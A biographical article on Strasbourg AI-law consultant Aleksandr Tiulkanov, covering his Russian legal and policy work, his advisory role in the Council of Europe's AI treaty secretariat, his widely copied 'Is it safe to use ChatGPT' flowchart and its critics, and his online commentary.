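# Aleksandr Tiulkanov: career in technology law, Council of Europe policy work and AI Act consulting

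## Legal training and work in Russia, to 2021

Aleksandr Tiulkanov is a lawyer in Strasbourg who specialises in the European Union's rules on artificial intelligence. He advises companies and public bodies through his own consultancy, which his StandICT.eu expert profile lists as Responsible Innovations. He also teaches a course on the EU's AI Act and helps to write the technical standards that accompany it. Many people who have never read the Act know him for a flowchart on when it is safe to use ChatGPT, which others copied widely from 2023. He began his career in commercial law in Russia, and most of the public information about that period comes from Tiulkanov himself.

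### The GDPR, the AI Act and the Council of Europe

Two EU laws recur throughout his career. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, to use such data, and the rules are stricter for sensitive kinds such as ethnic origin. Training an AI model on customer records is a use of personal data, so the GDPR covered part of AI before any AI law existed.

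The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems and models according to their risk. It bans a few uses and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists as risky, such as recruitment. Most of these requirements apply to the provider (the party that develops a system and puts it on the market), and fewer apply to the deployer (the party that uses it).

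The Council of Europe, often confused with the EU, is a separate human rights organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg. It works largely through treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, while an EU regulation applies directly to companies. Russia never belonged to the EU but was a member of the Council of Europe until March 2022, so Russian officials could take part in its early work on AI. The two organisations finished their AI rules almost simultaneously in summer 2024, as Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) point out in *Regulating AI from Europe*. The Council of Europe's text is a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. *The Relationship between the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, which compares the Act with the convention, found that their principles are compatible but that they differ in legal nature,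 the parties they bind and the detail of their requirements.

### Commercial law, Edinburgh and Deloitte

Tiulkanov's first degree is a Russian specialist degree in law, according to RegHorizon's *Aleksandr Tiulkanov*, a short biography from his time at the Council of Europe. The specialist degree is a single-stage qualification, normally taking five years, which Russian universities awarded before they adopted separate bachelor's and master's degrees. The biography gives neither the university nor the year. It credits him with more than 16 years of work as in-house counsel, outside counsel and policy expert. He joined the Council of Europe in 2021, so his career would have begun around the mid-2000s.

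Tiulkanov said on The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast that he started out as a generalist with a commercial focus. He advised organisations on their transactions, negotiated for them and sometimes litigated.

Tiulkanov turned to technology with a second law degree, an LL.M. (a master's in law) in Innovation, Technology and Law, which he began at the University of Edinburgh in 2015. He recalls that no regulation anywhere in the world was then aimed specifically at AI, and that other fields of law, above all data protection, covered only elements of it. This is roughly right, although a few places had rules for particular applications, such as Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars. The EU was still negotiating the GDPR in 2015, and the European Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. He told Reynolds that the discussions at Edinburgh were more or less academic and that he was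 happy to see them turn into real policy later.

With the GDPR "coming up", he moved to Deloitte Legal, the legal arm of the accounting and consulting group. The regulation mattered to lawyers outside the EU because it also applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. His clients were technology companies and other firms that collected, transferred and used data, in some cases to train AI models. He first advised on the data itself, and later on how companies could develop and sell models, or build them together by combining their datasets. Tiulkanov had by then practised both data protection and commercial law, and contracts for such joint projects involve both, because a lawyer has to settle whether each partner may lawfully hand over its customers' records, who will own the finished model and who may sell it.

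His phrase suggests that he joined before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. He does not say how long he stayed, at what rank or in which office, although he was living in Moscow before he left Russia. The Moscow office had a practice that would have suited him. In September 2016 Deloitte CIS (2016), the group's firm for Russia and neighbouring countries, announced that it had acquired a local law firm, Tolkachev and Partners, and would start providing legal services for technology projects. The law firm's founder, Artem Tolkachev, brought a team with him, and the firm had a record in structuring digital businesses, venture capital deals and litigation over internet censorship. Deloitte CIS said that clients needed help with technologies such as cloud computing, artificial intelligence and driverless vehicles because new regulation always lags behind them. Tiulkanov is not among the three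 lawyers named in the announcement, and it is not known whether he later worked with that team.

### The Skolkovo Foundation

On The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast, he said he went into "more core policy work" after Deloitte. He drafted some laws and proposals, analysed others and steered working groups on them. He did not name an employer, but it was probably the Skolkovo Foundation. In December 2020, *Results of 2020* (2020), a review of the year in AI regulation by ICT.Moscow, a site that covers the city's technology market, quoted an "Alexander Tyulkanov", the foundation's deputy department director for the regulation of cyberphysical systems. These are machines in which software senses and acts on the physical world, such as robots and self-driving cars.

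No public CV or profile confirms that this is the same man. Tiulkanov's RegHorizon biography does not mention Skolkovo, and neither does his profile on the social network Bluesky, though the profile does list Deloitte Legal and the Council of Europe. The match is an inference from name, field and date. "Tyulkanov" and "Tiulkanov" are two transliterations of one Russian surname, and the links to his LinkedIn posts that Tiulkanov shares on Bluesky contain the spelling "tyulka". The subject also fits his field, and the article appeared only months before he moved from Moscow to Strasbourg. The man ICT.Moscow interviewed is therefore probably Tiulkanov, but the views below are his only if the match is correct.

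Skolkovo is a technology hub outside Moscow. Dmitry Medvedev proposed it as president in November 2009 to stimulate a Russian counterpart to Silicon Valley (Nielsen, *Vekselberg Wants Medvedev in Skolkovo's Future*, 2012). The foundation behind it later took part in lawmaking. Sergei Izrailit headed its department for regulation of the digital environment from 2017 to 2022. According to *Sergei Izrailit*, a conference biography from Startup Village, the department was the "competence centre" for a federal project of almost the same name, which aimed to remove legal obstacles to digital business as part of the national programme Digital Economy of the Russian Federation. In 2018 the competence centre commissioned the law firm Dentons to make a comprehensive study of AI regulation (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, 2025). Tyulkanov's title suggests a post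 in or near Izrailit's department, and such work would fit what Tiulkanov told Reynolds about drafts and working groups.

### The 2020 Concept for AI and robotics

The main Russian policy document of that period is the government's *Концепция развития регулирования отношений в сфере технологий искусственного интеллекта и робототехники* (roughly, "Concept for developing the regulation of AI and robotics"). Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin approved it on 19 August 2020, to run until 2024. He ordered federal ministries to follow it when making policy and gave them three months to propose ways of carrying it out. The Concept is a plan for future rules and placed no duties on companies by itself.

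Its priority was to stimulate the development and use of AI, and the principles follow from that:

- Restrictive rules are for cases where a technology carries an objectively high risk of harm to people, their rights, or the interests of society and the state. The mere fact that a system uses AI is no reason to restrict it.
- Where possible, industry codes, ethical rules and voluntary standards should do the work of legislation.
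- Lawmakers should avoid a single legal definition of artificial intelligence for all sectors, since medicine and transport may need different ones.
- The state may not require proof that a product conforms to standards before the standards exist.
- New products should go through "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company can test a system under temporary special rules, and lawmakers can later write the successful rules into ordinary law.
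- AI systems may take legally significant decisions only in selected cases, where this makes objective sense and does not threaten fundamental rights, defence or state security.

The drafters acknowledged that views differ widely on the right balance between citizens, business and the state, and they left the most disputed questions open, including liability. They saw no need for a radical change in the law but wanted further work on who pays when a highly autonomous system causes damage, with compulsory insurance and compensation funds among the options.

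Like the later AI Act, the Concept ties restrictions to risk. The EU put binding requirements for a list of uses into one regulation, while Russia began with incentives and experiments and left the restrictions to later rules for each sector. Russia still had no general AI law when Neznamov and colleagues reviewed the results in 2025. They reported that the authorities had carried out more than half of the Concept's provisions by late 2024, and counted 16 sandboxes, most of them in transport and health. All three work at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops AI itself, so the assessment comes from an interested party.

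### Access to data and international rules

Tiulkanov counted the government's approval of the Concept among the key events of 2020 because it gave the market guidelines on how regulation would develop. ICT.Moscow quoted him as a commentator, not as one of the Concept's drafters. He singled out access to data, saying the government had agreed that Russian developers need special conditions of access, including to anonymised personal data, provided that there are measures to protect citizens. "There is no artificial intelligence without datasets for training," he said. He added that nobody was proposing to legalise every sale of personal data or its arbitrary use, and that the authorities were making it possible to use data for research and machine learning in "data sandboxes", which are controlled settings with their own rules.

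He stayed close to the official text on this. The Russian Government had observed that existing information law served mainly to keep data confidential and protect personal data. It called for special regimes that would let developers use data, including personal data, for research and AI training, with anonymisation as one safeguard. It also wanted looser rules for data that was already anonymised.

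When Tyulkanov spoke of anonymised data under safeguards, the government had accepted the principle, but no bill before parliament yet contained the definition that developers were asking for. Andrey Neznamov, who then ran a Sberbank centre for data research for government bodies, told ICT.Moscow that business wanted Russian law to recognise irreversible anonymisation, after which nobody can connect the data with a particular person. A bill to amend the personal data law reached the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, in July 2020, but its sponsors had removed the provisions on anonymisation. Neznamov saw "little progress" on access to data.

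The two men also differed over international rules, or at least over how much to hope for from them. Tiulkanov had earlier told ICT.Moscow that countries could solve some problems only together, namely setting technical standards for AI and agreeing on a common approach to human-centred regulation. He suggested doing this through ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), UNESCO and the Council of Europe, which he thought could take Russian developers' interests into account during drafting.

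ISO, UNESCO and the Council of Europe all had work on AI under way when their speakers addressed a Moscow conference on 8 December 2020, which MGIMO's *AI Global Dimension* (2021) summarises. An ISO editor described a technical report on ethical and societal concerns about AI and thanked Russian experts for contributing to it. UNESCO's speaker argued that universal standards need an effective global regulatory tool. Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe said his organisation was considering a new legal instrument because ethical guidelines are not binding and so are no use in court to someone who has been harmed. The Council's committee on AI, CAHAI, was then finishing a study of whether a treaty was feasible.

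Neznamov was warier, telling ICT.Moscow that international regulation might run against national interests, an especially sensitive issue for AI. He said that AI is a general concept, that each field of application will need its own rules, and that countries differ in their technical maturity, culture and legal systems. He called fitting everything to one general template a "dead-end road" that could destroy the industry. He still thought general global rules for AI were necessary, though very difficult to achieve, so the disagreement was over how general they should be. His objection perhaps applies least to Tyulkanov's examples (standards and broad human-centred principles), since both leave room for separate rules on medicine or transport.

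His preference for international work was also consistent with Russian policy. In the Concept, the Russian Government asked for Russia to participate actively in drafting at the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the Council of Europe and the United Nations, to protect national interests and open foreign markets to Russian developers.

### The claim to have drafted rules for "two nations"

On his Bluesky profile, Tiulkanov writes that he "drafted AI and data regulation and policy for two nations". Russia is presumably one of them, given the policy work he describes before his move to Strasbourg in 2021. He does not name the other. The claim currently rests on his word alone, as no public source names the second country or connects him with a particular bill, decree or strategy. "Regulation and policy" could mean a statute in force or a working group's proposal that went no further.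 On The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast, he spoke only of "some laws, proposals", without saying whether any government adopted them.

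## The Council of Europe and the AI treaty, from 2021

Tiulkanov told The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast that he was invited to work at the Council of Europe and moved from Moscow to Strasbourg in 2021. The earliest known document that names him is the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021) for a July session of CAHAI, the organisation's temporary committee on artificial intelligence. Its list of participants includes "Alexsandr TIULKANOV" in the committee's secretariat as "Special advisor on digital developments", and RegHorizon gives almost the same title. He was therefore one of the staff who prepare papers and run meetings for the member states' delegates, who take the decisions.

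### CAHAI and the elements of a treaty

The Committee of Ministers, where the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies make the organisation's decisions, gave CAHAI its terms of reference in September 2019. CAHAI finished its first task, the feasibility study, in December 2020, some months before Tiulkanov's name first appears. At a meeting in Hamburg in May 2021, the ministers gave priority to a legal framework for AI, possibly a binding treaty with general rules for all sectors.

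CAHAI spent the rest of 2021 on its second task, setting out what a treaty might contain. It had asked outsiders for views and received 260 replies, 49 of them from state bodies. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) on the consultation describes much support for binding rules, especially for high-risk uses, and no clear majority for or against a ban on facial recognition. Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank, who had warned in 2020 against using one template for all AI rules, co-chaired the group behind the consultation. He stressed that the replies did not bind CAHAI.

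At the July session, the delegations disagreed on several basic points. Some wanted common rules on civil liability, while others saw this as a matter for national law. No position on how to treat research had a clear majority. Military use was in principle outside the organisation's competence, but some delegations wanted to cover civilian uses of dual-use technology so that nobody could use the military exception to avoid the rules.

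The secretariat then wrote a draft paper on the elements of a treaty, which CAHAI's Legal Frameworks Group read for the first time on 20 and 21 September. Tiulkanov is on the secretariat's list for that meeting too. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021), CAHAI's chair, Gregor Strojin, reminded the group that it was not negotiating a treaty and that the paper could only be a "grocery list" for those who would negotiate one. The group agreed that a future treaty should contain minimum safeguards for all AI applications and specific provisions for high-risk ones. It also decided that the paper should give criteria for banning a system but not name examples.

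CAHAI unanimously adopted the finished paper at its last session, from 30 November to 2 December 2021, and sent it to the Committee of Ministers. According to the Council of Europe's *The CAHAI held its 6th and final plenary meeting*, the paper outlines what binding or non-binding instruments could contain.

### Negotiations and the Framework Convention

A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. It brought together member states and observer states such as Canada, Japan and the United States, along with the EU, other international organisations, companies and civil society groups, according to ICC's *Meeting Report 2nd CAI Council of Europe* (2022). Its first session took place in Rome from 4 to 6 April 2022. The first full text, the "zero draft", is dated 6 January 2023. The committee examined one of its chapters in Strasbourg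 the following week, according to *Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*.

In September 2022 the deadline for a draft was November 2023, but the talks overran. In December 2023 the committee decided to publish the text while it was still preparing for the third and final reading (Digital Watch, *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*). The last session ran from 11 to 14 March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

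The convention requires each party to ensure that activities involving AI systems, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and the protection of privacy. Parties must assess and reduce risks and provide a way to complain. If an AI system has significantly affected people's rights, parties must give them enough information to challenge its decisions. Parties must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These duties cover public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, each party must address the risks, either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking other suitable measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national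 security. Most research is exempt until a system is ready for use.

Several of these choices resemble CAHAI's 2021 conclusions. The convention covers AI that may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, sets general principles for all such systems and lets the parties decide what to ban. It also has no common rules on civil liability, a question CAHAI had left open.

Ten parties signed the treaty on the first day, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Signing alone does not oblige them to carry out the treaty. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. None had ratified it by mid-2025. The Council of Europe has since set up another committee, CDNET, for digital technologies. The Council of Europe (2026) notes in a draft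 report from April that members had yet to settle whether CDNET would deal only with AI or also with other new technologies.

### Advice to the secretariat

Tiulkanov told The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast that he arrived when the feasibility study was complete and the Council of Europe was preparing to negotiate. He gave policy advice and analysis to the secretariat and its senior officials, and said this work was taken into account in the convention "to some extent". He said he did not take part in the negotiations as such and did not want to exaggerate his "humble contributions".

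The documents fit this account, listing him in the secretariat in July, September and October 2021, when CAHAI was working on the elements paper. The October meeting was of CAHAI's Policy Development Group and dealt with a method for assessing the impact of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe lists only six people in the secretariat for that meeting, including a trainee, and Tiulkanov was the only one with the title of adviser. In such a small team he probably saw much of the drafting, although there is no record of which parts he worked on.

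An adviser in this position can influence a treaty mainly before the negotiations start, because the secretariat decides how to present the options and writes the text that delegates read. The secretariat wrote the September draft with input from the group's two chairs and an outside scientific expert. Later, when the negotiations opened in Rome, it also had to explain the earlier work to the delegates, according to the Council of Europe's *Opening of the First Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

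The delegates could change any of it, however, and in September 2021 they did:

- They removed a reference to conformity assessments, which are checks that a product meets legal requirements, because these fell outside the Council of Europe's remit.
- The draft called for the "establishment" of national supervisory authorities. The group changed this to "designation", since some countries might already have a suitable body.
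- A passage on new rights had to make clear that it meant strengthening existing rights and filling gaps in the law.
- The future committee of the treaty's parties would "support" the treaty and no longer "oversee" it.

The elements paper then went to the Committee of Ministers, which could decide what to do with it, and the negotiating states could still depart from it. An adviser has no vote at any of these stages, so an adviser's arguments and wording can shape the treaty only if the governments accept them.

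Tracing any line of the convention to Tiulkanov is probably impossible. The September draft was restricted. The final *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021) records that CAHAI, at its last session, instructed the secretariat to pass the working groups' material to the new committee but not to the public. Secretariat papers also do not normally name the staff who wrote them. His claim of "to some extent" is plausible, but it rests on his word.

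### Contacts with digital companies

The second part of his job concerned companies in the digital services market. Tiulkanov said he helped to steer the Council of Europe's dealings with them, again "to some extent", but he did not name any company or project.

The Council of Europe has had a formal partnership with internet companies and their trade associations since 2017. In its material for partners, it offers them a better understanding of its legal frameworks, access to its network of member and observer states, and a chance to inform its digital policies. It argues that their participation leads to well-written and realistic rules. The partnership lets companies comment early on rules that may later restrict them, although they attend the AI committees as observers and cannot vote.

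Technology companies' interest in the treaty was uneven. Telefónica, the Spanish telecoms group, was the only partner company at the September 2021 meeting. IBM, Microsoft and AT&T also sent people to the first negotiating session, but Apple, Google and Facebook did not. Facebook's parent company, Meta, sent five people to the second session. Tiulkanov's own role is not clear from these attendance records, but he had relevant experience from advising technology companies as a lawyer at Deloitte.

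### When he left

No public document gives the date Tiulkanov left the Council of Europe, and he has not publicly given a reason. The October 2021 list is the last known to include him. He is not among the secretariat staff on the participant lists for April 2022, when the first session of the negotiations took place, September 2022 or January 2023. His absence supports his statement that he did not negotiate, but it does not prove that he had already left, because the lists cover only the staff assigned to one committee and his job also included work with companies.

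By January 2023 he was publicly describing himself as an AI and data policy lawyer. In June 2023 Voicebot, a site about voice technology and AI, described him in its podcast notes as a researcher at the Center for International Intellectual Property Studies, an institute in Strasbourg, who also worked independently with government agencies. He therefore left between October 2021 and June 2023, probably before January 2023.

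### Stronger descriptions of his influence

The Voicebot notes, *Aleksandr Tiulkanov on AI Policy, Laws, Regulation, and What We Really Need*, call his work at the Council of Europe "influential" but cite no provision, paper or colleague to support this. He claims less himself. "Influential" may be fair if it means that senior officials read his advice, but there is no public evidence that he shaped the treaty.

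According to the notes, he also worked for "several governments, including the Council of Europe". The Council of Europe is not a government. Without it, the claim is close to his own statement that he drafted rules for two nations.

Voicebot's third claim, that the Council of Europe was "a key player in the latest EU AI regulatory framework", is wrong if it refers to the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act, and the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union negotiated and adopted it. The Council of Europe had no vote. It is easy to confuse with the Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from the EU's member states.

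The two projects were linked. Claudia Luciani, a director at the Council of Europe, told CAHAI's consultation group in June 2021 that the organisations were exchanging views regularly and that their work was complementary. According to the Council of Europe's summary of her remarks, the EU's proposal rested on the internal market and the protection of personal data, while the Council of Europe could add value on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Commission officials attended meetings of both CAHAI and its successor. Tiulkanov says he followed the AI Act closely from the start, so he may well have done so in this job, but that does not mean he helped to write it.

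According to the notes to the Data Diva episode, his career included work with "global institutions such as the United Nations and the Council of Europe". He does not mention the United Nations in the interview, and no other public source connects him with a post there. The phrase could be a mistake, or it could refer to ordinary contact between organisations, since UNESCO and the office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy both reported on their AI work at the July 2021 CAHAI session. The notes are weak evidence for a job at the United Nations, because they also credit him with ideas about decentralised governance and the teaching of computer science that he does not put forward in the interview.

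## The ChatGPT flowchart and his public commentary, from 2023

Tiulkanov's best-known work is a one-page flowchart called "Is it safe to use ChatGPT for your task?" He published it in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chatbots like ChatGPT compose text from patterns in their training material, so they can produce fluent, confident answers that are false, known as hallucinations. The flowchart helps users decide whether a hallucination would matter for their task and, if so, whether they could catch it.

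### The three questions

ACU's *AI basics*, a guide for students at Australian Catholic University, gives the full text. The user answers up to three questions:

- Does it matter if the output is true? If not, ChatGPT is safe to use and the user can stop there.
- Do you have the expertise to verify that the output is accurate? If not, it is unsafe to use ChatGPT.
- Are you able and willing to take full responsibility (legal, moral and so on) for inaccuracies you miss? If not, it is again unsafe. If so, it is "possible" to use ChatGPT, and the user must check every word and sentence for accuracy and common sense.

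The flowchart labels ChatGPT "safe" only for tasks in which truth does not matter. For other tasks, it either rules out using ChatGPT or allows it only if the user does additional work. It requires expertise because hallucinations look plausible, and a layperson can read a false answer closely without noticing the error. Experts also miss errors, so they must accept responsibility for any they miss.

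Someone who wants a name for a new dog would answer no to the flowchart's first question, because a name like "Biscuit" cannot be inaccurate. ChatGPT is therefore safe to use.

Citing case law in a court filing is different, since the judge will rely on the cases. A person without legal training usually has to stop at the question about expertise. A lawyer who can look up judgments and accepts the professional consequences of a mistake reaches the outcome "possible", but then has to open each judgment and confirm that it exists, contains the quoted passage and supports the argument.

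Lawyers have skipped that step. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and had accepted its assurance. He had the training to check the citations properly but did not use it. Mondaq's *Citing Ghosts*, an article on legal responsibility for hallucinations, cites a study in which even AI tools built for legal research gave inaccurate or unfounded references 17% to 33% of the time. The figures match those of a 2024 Stanford study, so they probably describe older versions of the tools.

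Everyday factual questions are easier to check. A question about a voter registration deadline would end in "possible" for most people because they can look up the answer on an official election website, but they could also have gone there first. The flowchart doesn't cover whether checking the output would take longer than doing the task without ChatGPT, although for many factual questions this determines whether a chatbot is useful.

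In a June 2025 Bluesky post, Tiulkanov (2025) summed up his old advice as "Verify all outputs before using them". He presented it alongside a recent remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that people trust ChatGPT a great deal although it hallucinates. The summary is stricter than the flowchart, which requires no checking when it doesn't matter whether the output is true.

The advice also assumes that a person reads the output before anything happens. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email on a user's behalf, often act without this review. In July 2025 Tiulkanov warned against their "thoughtless adoption", commenting on an example about access to a mailbox. He advised the same caution before giving an agent access to anything else.

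### Copies and adaptations

Tiulkanov released the flowchart under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone copy or change it if they credit him and indicate any changes. It was circulating by February 2023, when a critic in Vienna came across it. In April, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, included it in a guide for universities, which made it available to a much larger academic audience. University College Dublin's *UNESCO Quick Start Guide* credits the guide to Emma Sabzalieva and Arianna Valentini and describes it as an overview of how ChatGPT works, how universities can use it, and the main challenges and ethical questions.

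University libraries and writing centres adopted the chart. Royal Roads University in British Columbia credits it to Tiulkanov and cites the UNESCO guide as its source. Capilano University's *AI inaccuracy*, also from British Columbia, keeps the original wording, including the instruction to check every word. Université Laval's *Est-ce que je peux utiliser un robot conversationnel* ("Can I use a chatbot?") is a French adaptation from Quebec. These pages show that the chart reached several countries and two languages, but not how many students read or followed it.

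UNESCO published the chart, but there is no evidence that it employed Tiulkanov. The Laval credit, "A. Tiulkanov (UNESCO)", could easily suggest that he worked there. Credits like this one may be the source of the claim, in the notes to his Data Diva interview, that he had worked with the United Nations.

Some versions of the flowchart changed its result. The University of Arizona's data science institute, UA Data7, includes one in *Ethics of using AI* (2024), which cites UNESCO as its basis and does not name Tiulkanov.

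| Version | Last condition the user must meet | Result if truth does not matter | Result if the user meets every condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACU, original wording | Able and willing to take full responsibility for missed inaccuracies | Safe | Possible, if the user checks every word and sentence |
| Université Laval | Ready to take responsibility for any failings | "You can use one" | "You can use one" |
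| UA Data7 | Understands legal and moral responsibility for errors | Safe | Safe |

The Arizona version doesn't distinguish between being able to check something and having checked it. The original requires a researcher who can verify a list of references to do so, while Arizona's version lets the same researcher reach "safe" without looking up any of them. It also gives a legal citation the same result as a dog's name. The last condition is weaker too, because a person can understand who will be blamed for an error without being willing to take the blame. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* could have answered yes to all three of Arizona's questions. The same web page lists, among recent controversies, a lawyer caught submitting a brief written by ChatGPT.

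Laval's adaptation also gives both kinds of task the same result, but it avoids the word "safe", which had attracted criticism before UNESCO published the chart.

### Purgathofer's objections

Peter Purgathofer, a computer scientist at TU Wien in Vienna, wrote on his blog in February 2023 that the flowchart was so simplified that it was dangerous.

Purgathofer's main complaint was about users' data. He argued that OpenAI is a commercial company, so people should assume it makes money from whatever they type, and that its terms allowed it to collect, use and share data. He expected people to reveal a great deal. When Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, in the 1960s, people asked him to leave the room so they could discuss private matters with it. Purgathofer concluded that ChatGPT is "never safe".

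The objection to the flowchart is valid. A doctor who pastes in a patient's record and asks for a comic poem about it does not need the poem to be true, so the flowchart rates the use "safe", even though the doctor has disclosed medical data to an outside company. Samsung restricted its staff's use of such tools in spring 2023 after engineers put confidential source code into ChatGPT. Those engineers could presumably check code and answer for it, so they could have gone ahead under the flowchart. The gap is surprising because Tiulkanov is a lawyer who had spent years advising on data protection.

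"Never safe" goes too far, however. Purgathofer suspected that OpenAI was building detailed profiles of its users, mostly because he distrusted the company's founders and backers. The risk also depends on what the user types, and a request for dog names reveals very little.

Other guidance covers the risks of sharing data, which the flowchart omits. Royal Roads University tells students that the flowchart does not cover every risk, and warns them about entering original research results, proprietary information and Indigenous teachings, because nobody can remove such details from a model once it has trained on them. *Safe use of AI tools in a university environment*, a one-page chart from August 2023, includes the type of data and GDPR compliance among the things to consider. Adding a question at the top of Tiulkanov's chart about whether the user may share the input would have met most of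 the objection.

Purgathofer also argued that the question about truth fails for many outputs, because a song in the style of Nick Cave, unlike a statement of the Eiffel Tower's height, is neither true nor false. This misreads the flowchart. Its question is whether it matters if the output is true, and for a song the answer is no.

He had a stronger point when he asked whether using ChatGPT for the song was then safe. Text can do harm without containing a false statement. A job advertisement can put off older applicants, and a song can copy someone's lyrics. A user who thinks only about accuracy would reach "safe" on the flowchart for both, though its questions can't establish that they are. "Accurate enough to use" would have better described what the chart tests.

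The two men largely agree on responsibility. Purgathofer wondered whether anyone can take full responsibility for a chatbot's text, but he supported the idea if it meant that people who publish such text should answer for it as if they had written it themselves. For the same reason, he backed moves to ban AI systems as co-authors of scientific papers. Neither man deals with harm to third parties, such as a patient who is given a wrong drug dose and is not helped by the author's willingness to take the blame.

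His last objection was that the chart leaves out the workers who cleaned the training data and risked their mental health for very little money. *Time* magazine had reported the month before that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. This is a serious argument about whether to use ChatGPT at all. It is weaker as a criticism of the flowchart, which is meant to separate suitable tasks from unsuitable ones, because the workers' conditions are the same whatever the task.

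There is no known public reply from Tiulkanov.

### Training data and the "data centers" post

He did discuss personal data a few months later, though from the developer's side, in an interview that Voicebot (2023) released on 8 June. The interview also covered copyright, whether a chatbot can commit defamation and how urgently governments need to regulate generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

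The extracts published in *Aleksandr Tiulkanov on AI Policy, Laws, Regulation, and What We Really Need* concern scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. Tiulkanov accepted that people who put information online did not necessarily expect anyone to train AI on it, but he thought a responsible developer could use it with precautions. The developer is not trying to target anyone in particular, but combining data about many people creates a new danger because someone might access the collection without permission. He therefore recommended anonymising the data before combining it. He also mentioned pseudonymising, which replaces names with codes that the holder of a key can reverse.

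He said he didn't "see a big difference" between collecting data for machine learning and crawling the web to build a search index, as Google does. He considered Google's crawling generally compliant with data protection law.

The comparison is fair about the copying. In both cases a company collects public pages in bulk, without asking each person they mention, and uses them for a new purpose. The comparison is weaker on what happens afterwards, because a search engine sends readers to the original page and can drop a result. Since 2014 EU law has required search engines to remove some results about a person on request. A trained model does not normally direct readers to the pages it learned from, and removing one person's details from it is very hard. Complete anonymisation would solve this, but a passage about the mayor of a named town identifies the mayor even without a name. The comparison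 also does not settle copyright, which depends partly on whether the new product competes with the original.

Like the man quoted in the 2020 ICT.Moscow article, who may have been him, Tiulkanov held roughly that developers need data and that the law should let them have it under safeguards. A later court decision was consistent with this view. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, in Germany, refused in urgent proceedings to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by its adult users. Tiulkanov reported on Bluesky that the court had accepted "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that does not require consent. A month earlier he had given his followers links to the forms for objecting to Meta's plan.

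The Voicebot notes also mention a "colorfully-titled" post by Tiulkanov, "Let's not bomb the AI data centers just yet". Only the title is known. The post is probably a reply to a March 2023 essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The wording and the date fit, and the title suggests that Tiulkanov thought this premature.

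### LinkedIn, Bluesky and Patreon

Tiulkanov's main platform is LinkedIn, where he publishes posts, longer articles and graphics. He also writes a newsletter on privacy and AI governance. He does not appear to have a Substack publication.

Debbie Reynolds, host of The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast, introduced him on the show as a LinkedIn "Top Voice". He played this down, saying he had posted steadily for some time and "somehow I got noticed". LinkedIn has given the label both to people its editors invited and, until 2024, to members who contributed often to its collaborative articles. Reynolds did not say which kind he had. She said his posts made her laugh.

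Tiulkanov's jokes are often for specialists. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to several digital laws, a package known as the Digital Omnibus, and put its AI Act changes in a separate proposal. "Omnibus" is Latin for "for all", so Tiulkanov renamed the package the "Digital Duobus", or "for two".

Much of his Bluesky feed points readers to LinkedIn for details, to the page for his AI Act course, or to the subscription platform Patreon, so his free commentary also advertises his paid work. In summer 2025 he gave webinars on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together and on general-purpose AI models. He then put the recordings on Patreon, where only paying subscribers could access the one on general-purpose models.

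He is blunter on Bluesky than in his interviews. When the US Senate voted in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, he called the technology lobbyists who objected "hysterical". He complains about AI slop (low-quality generated content) and regularly tells people to check things. In May 2025 he scolded people for believing a rumour about a news photograph and linked to the picture agency's copy, which he said clearly showed a paper tissue and a cocktail pick.

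His short posts can be too sweeping. In June 2025 he wrote that training models on generated content causes "model collapse", a loss of quality and variety, and that people were spoiling the internet for future models by filling it with AI text. Researchers have produced such a collapse by training successive models on the output of earlier ones. But it is much less of a problem when developers also train on human-written text and select the generated text carefully, and AI companies now routinely train on generated data.

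### The dispute over DLA Piper's guide

Tiulkanov's sharpest public criticism was of a guide to the AI Act by DLA Piper, one of the world's largest law firms. On 20 April 2025 he wrote on Bluesky that the guide was "full of errors". He said he had first commented on a post sharing the guide, but that the poster deleted his comments, which he described as factual and not personal. He then published the criticism in his own LinkedIn post, which he called a public service because the guide had "allegedly" already reached thousands of the firm's clients.

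Less than half an hour later, he announced that "the DLA Piper guy" had deleted the original post and a repost containing the critique. He said he had saved everything, and he shared it through a short link ending in "pipergate".

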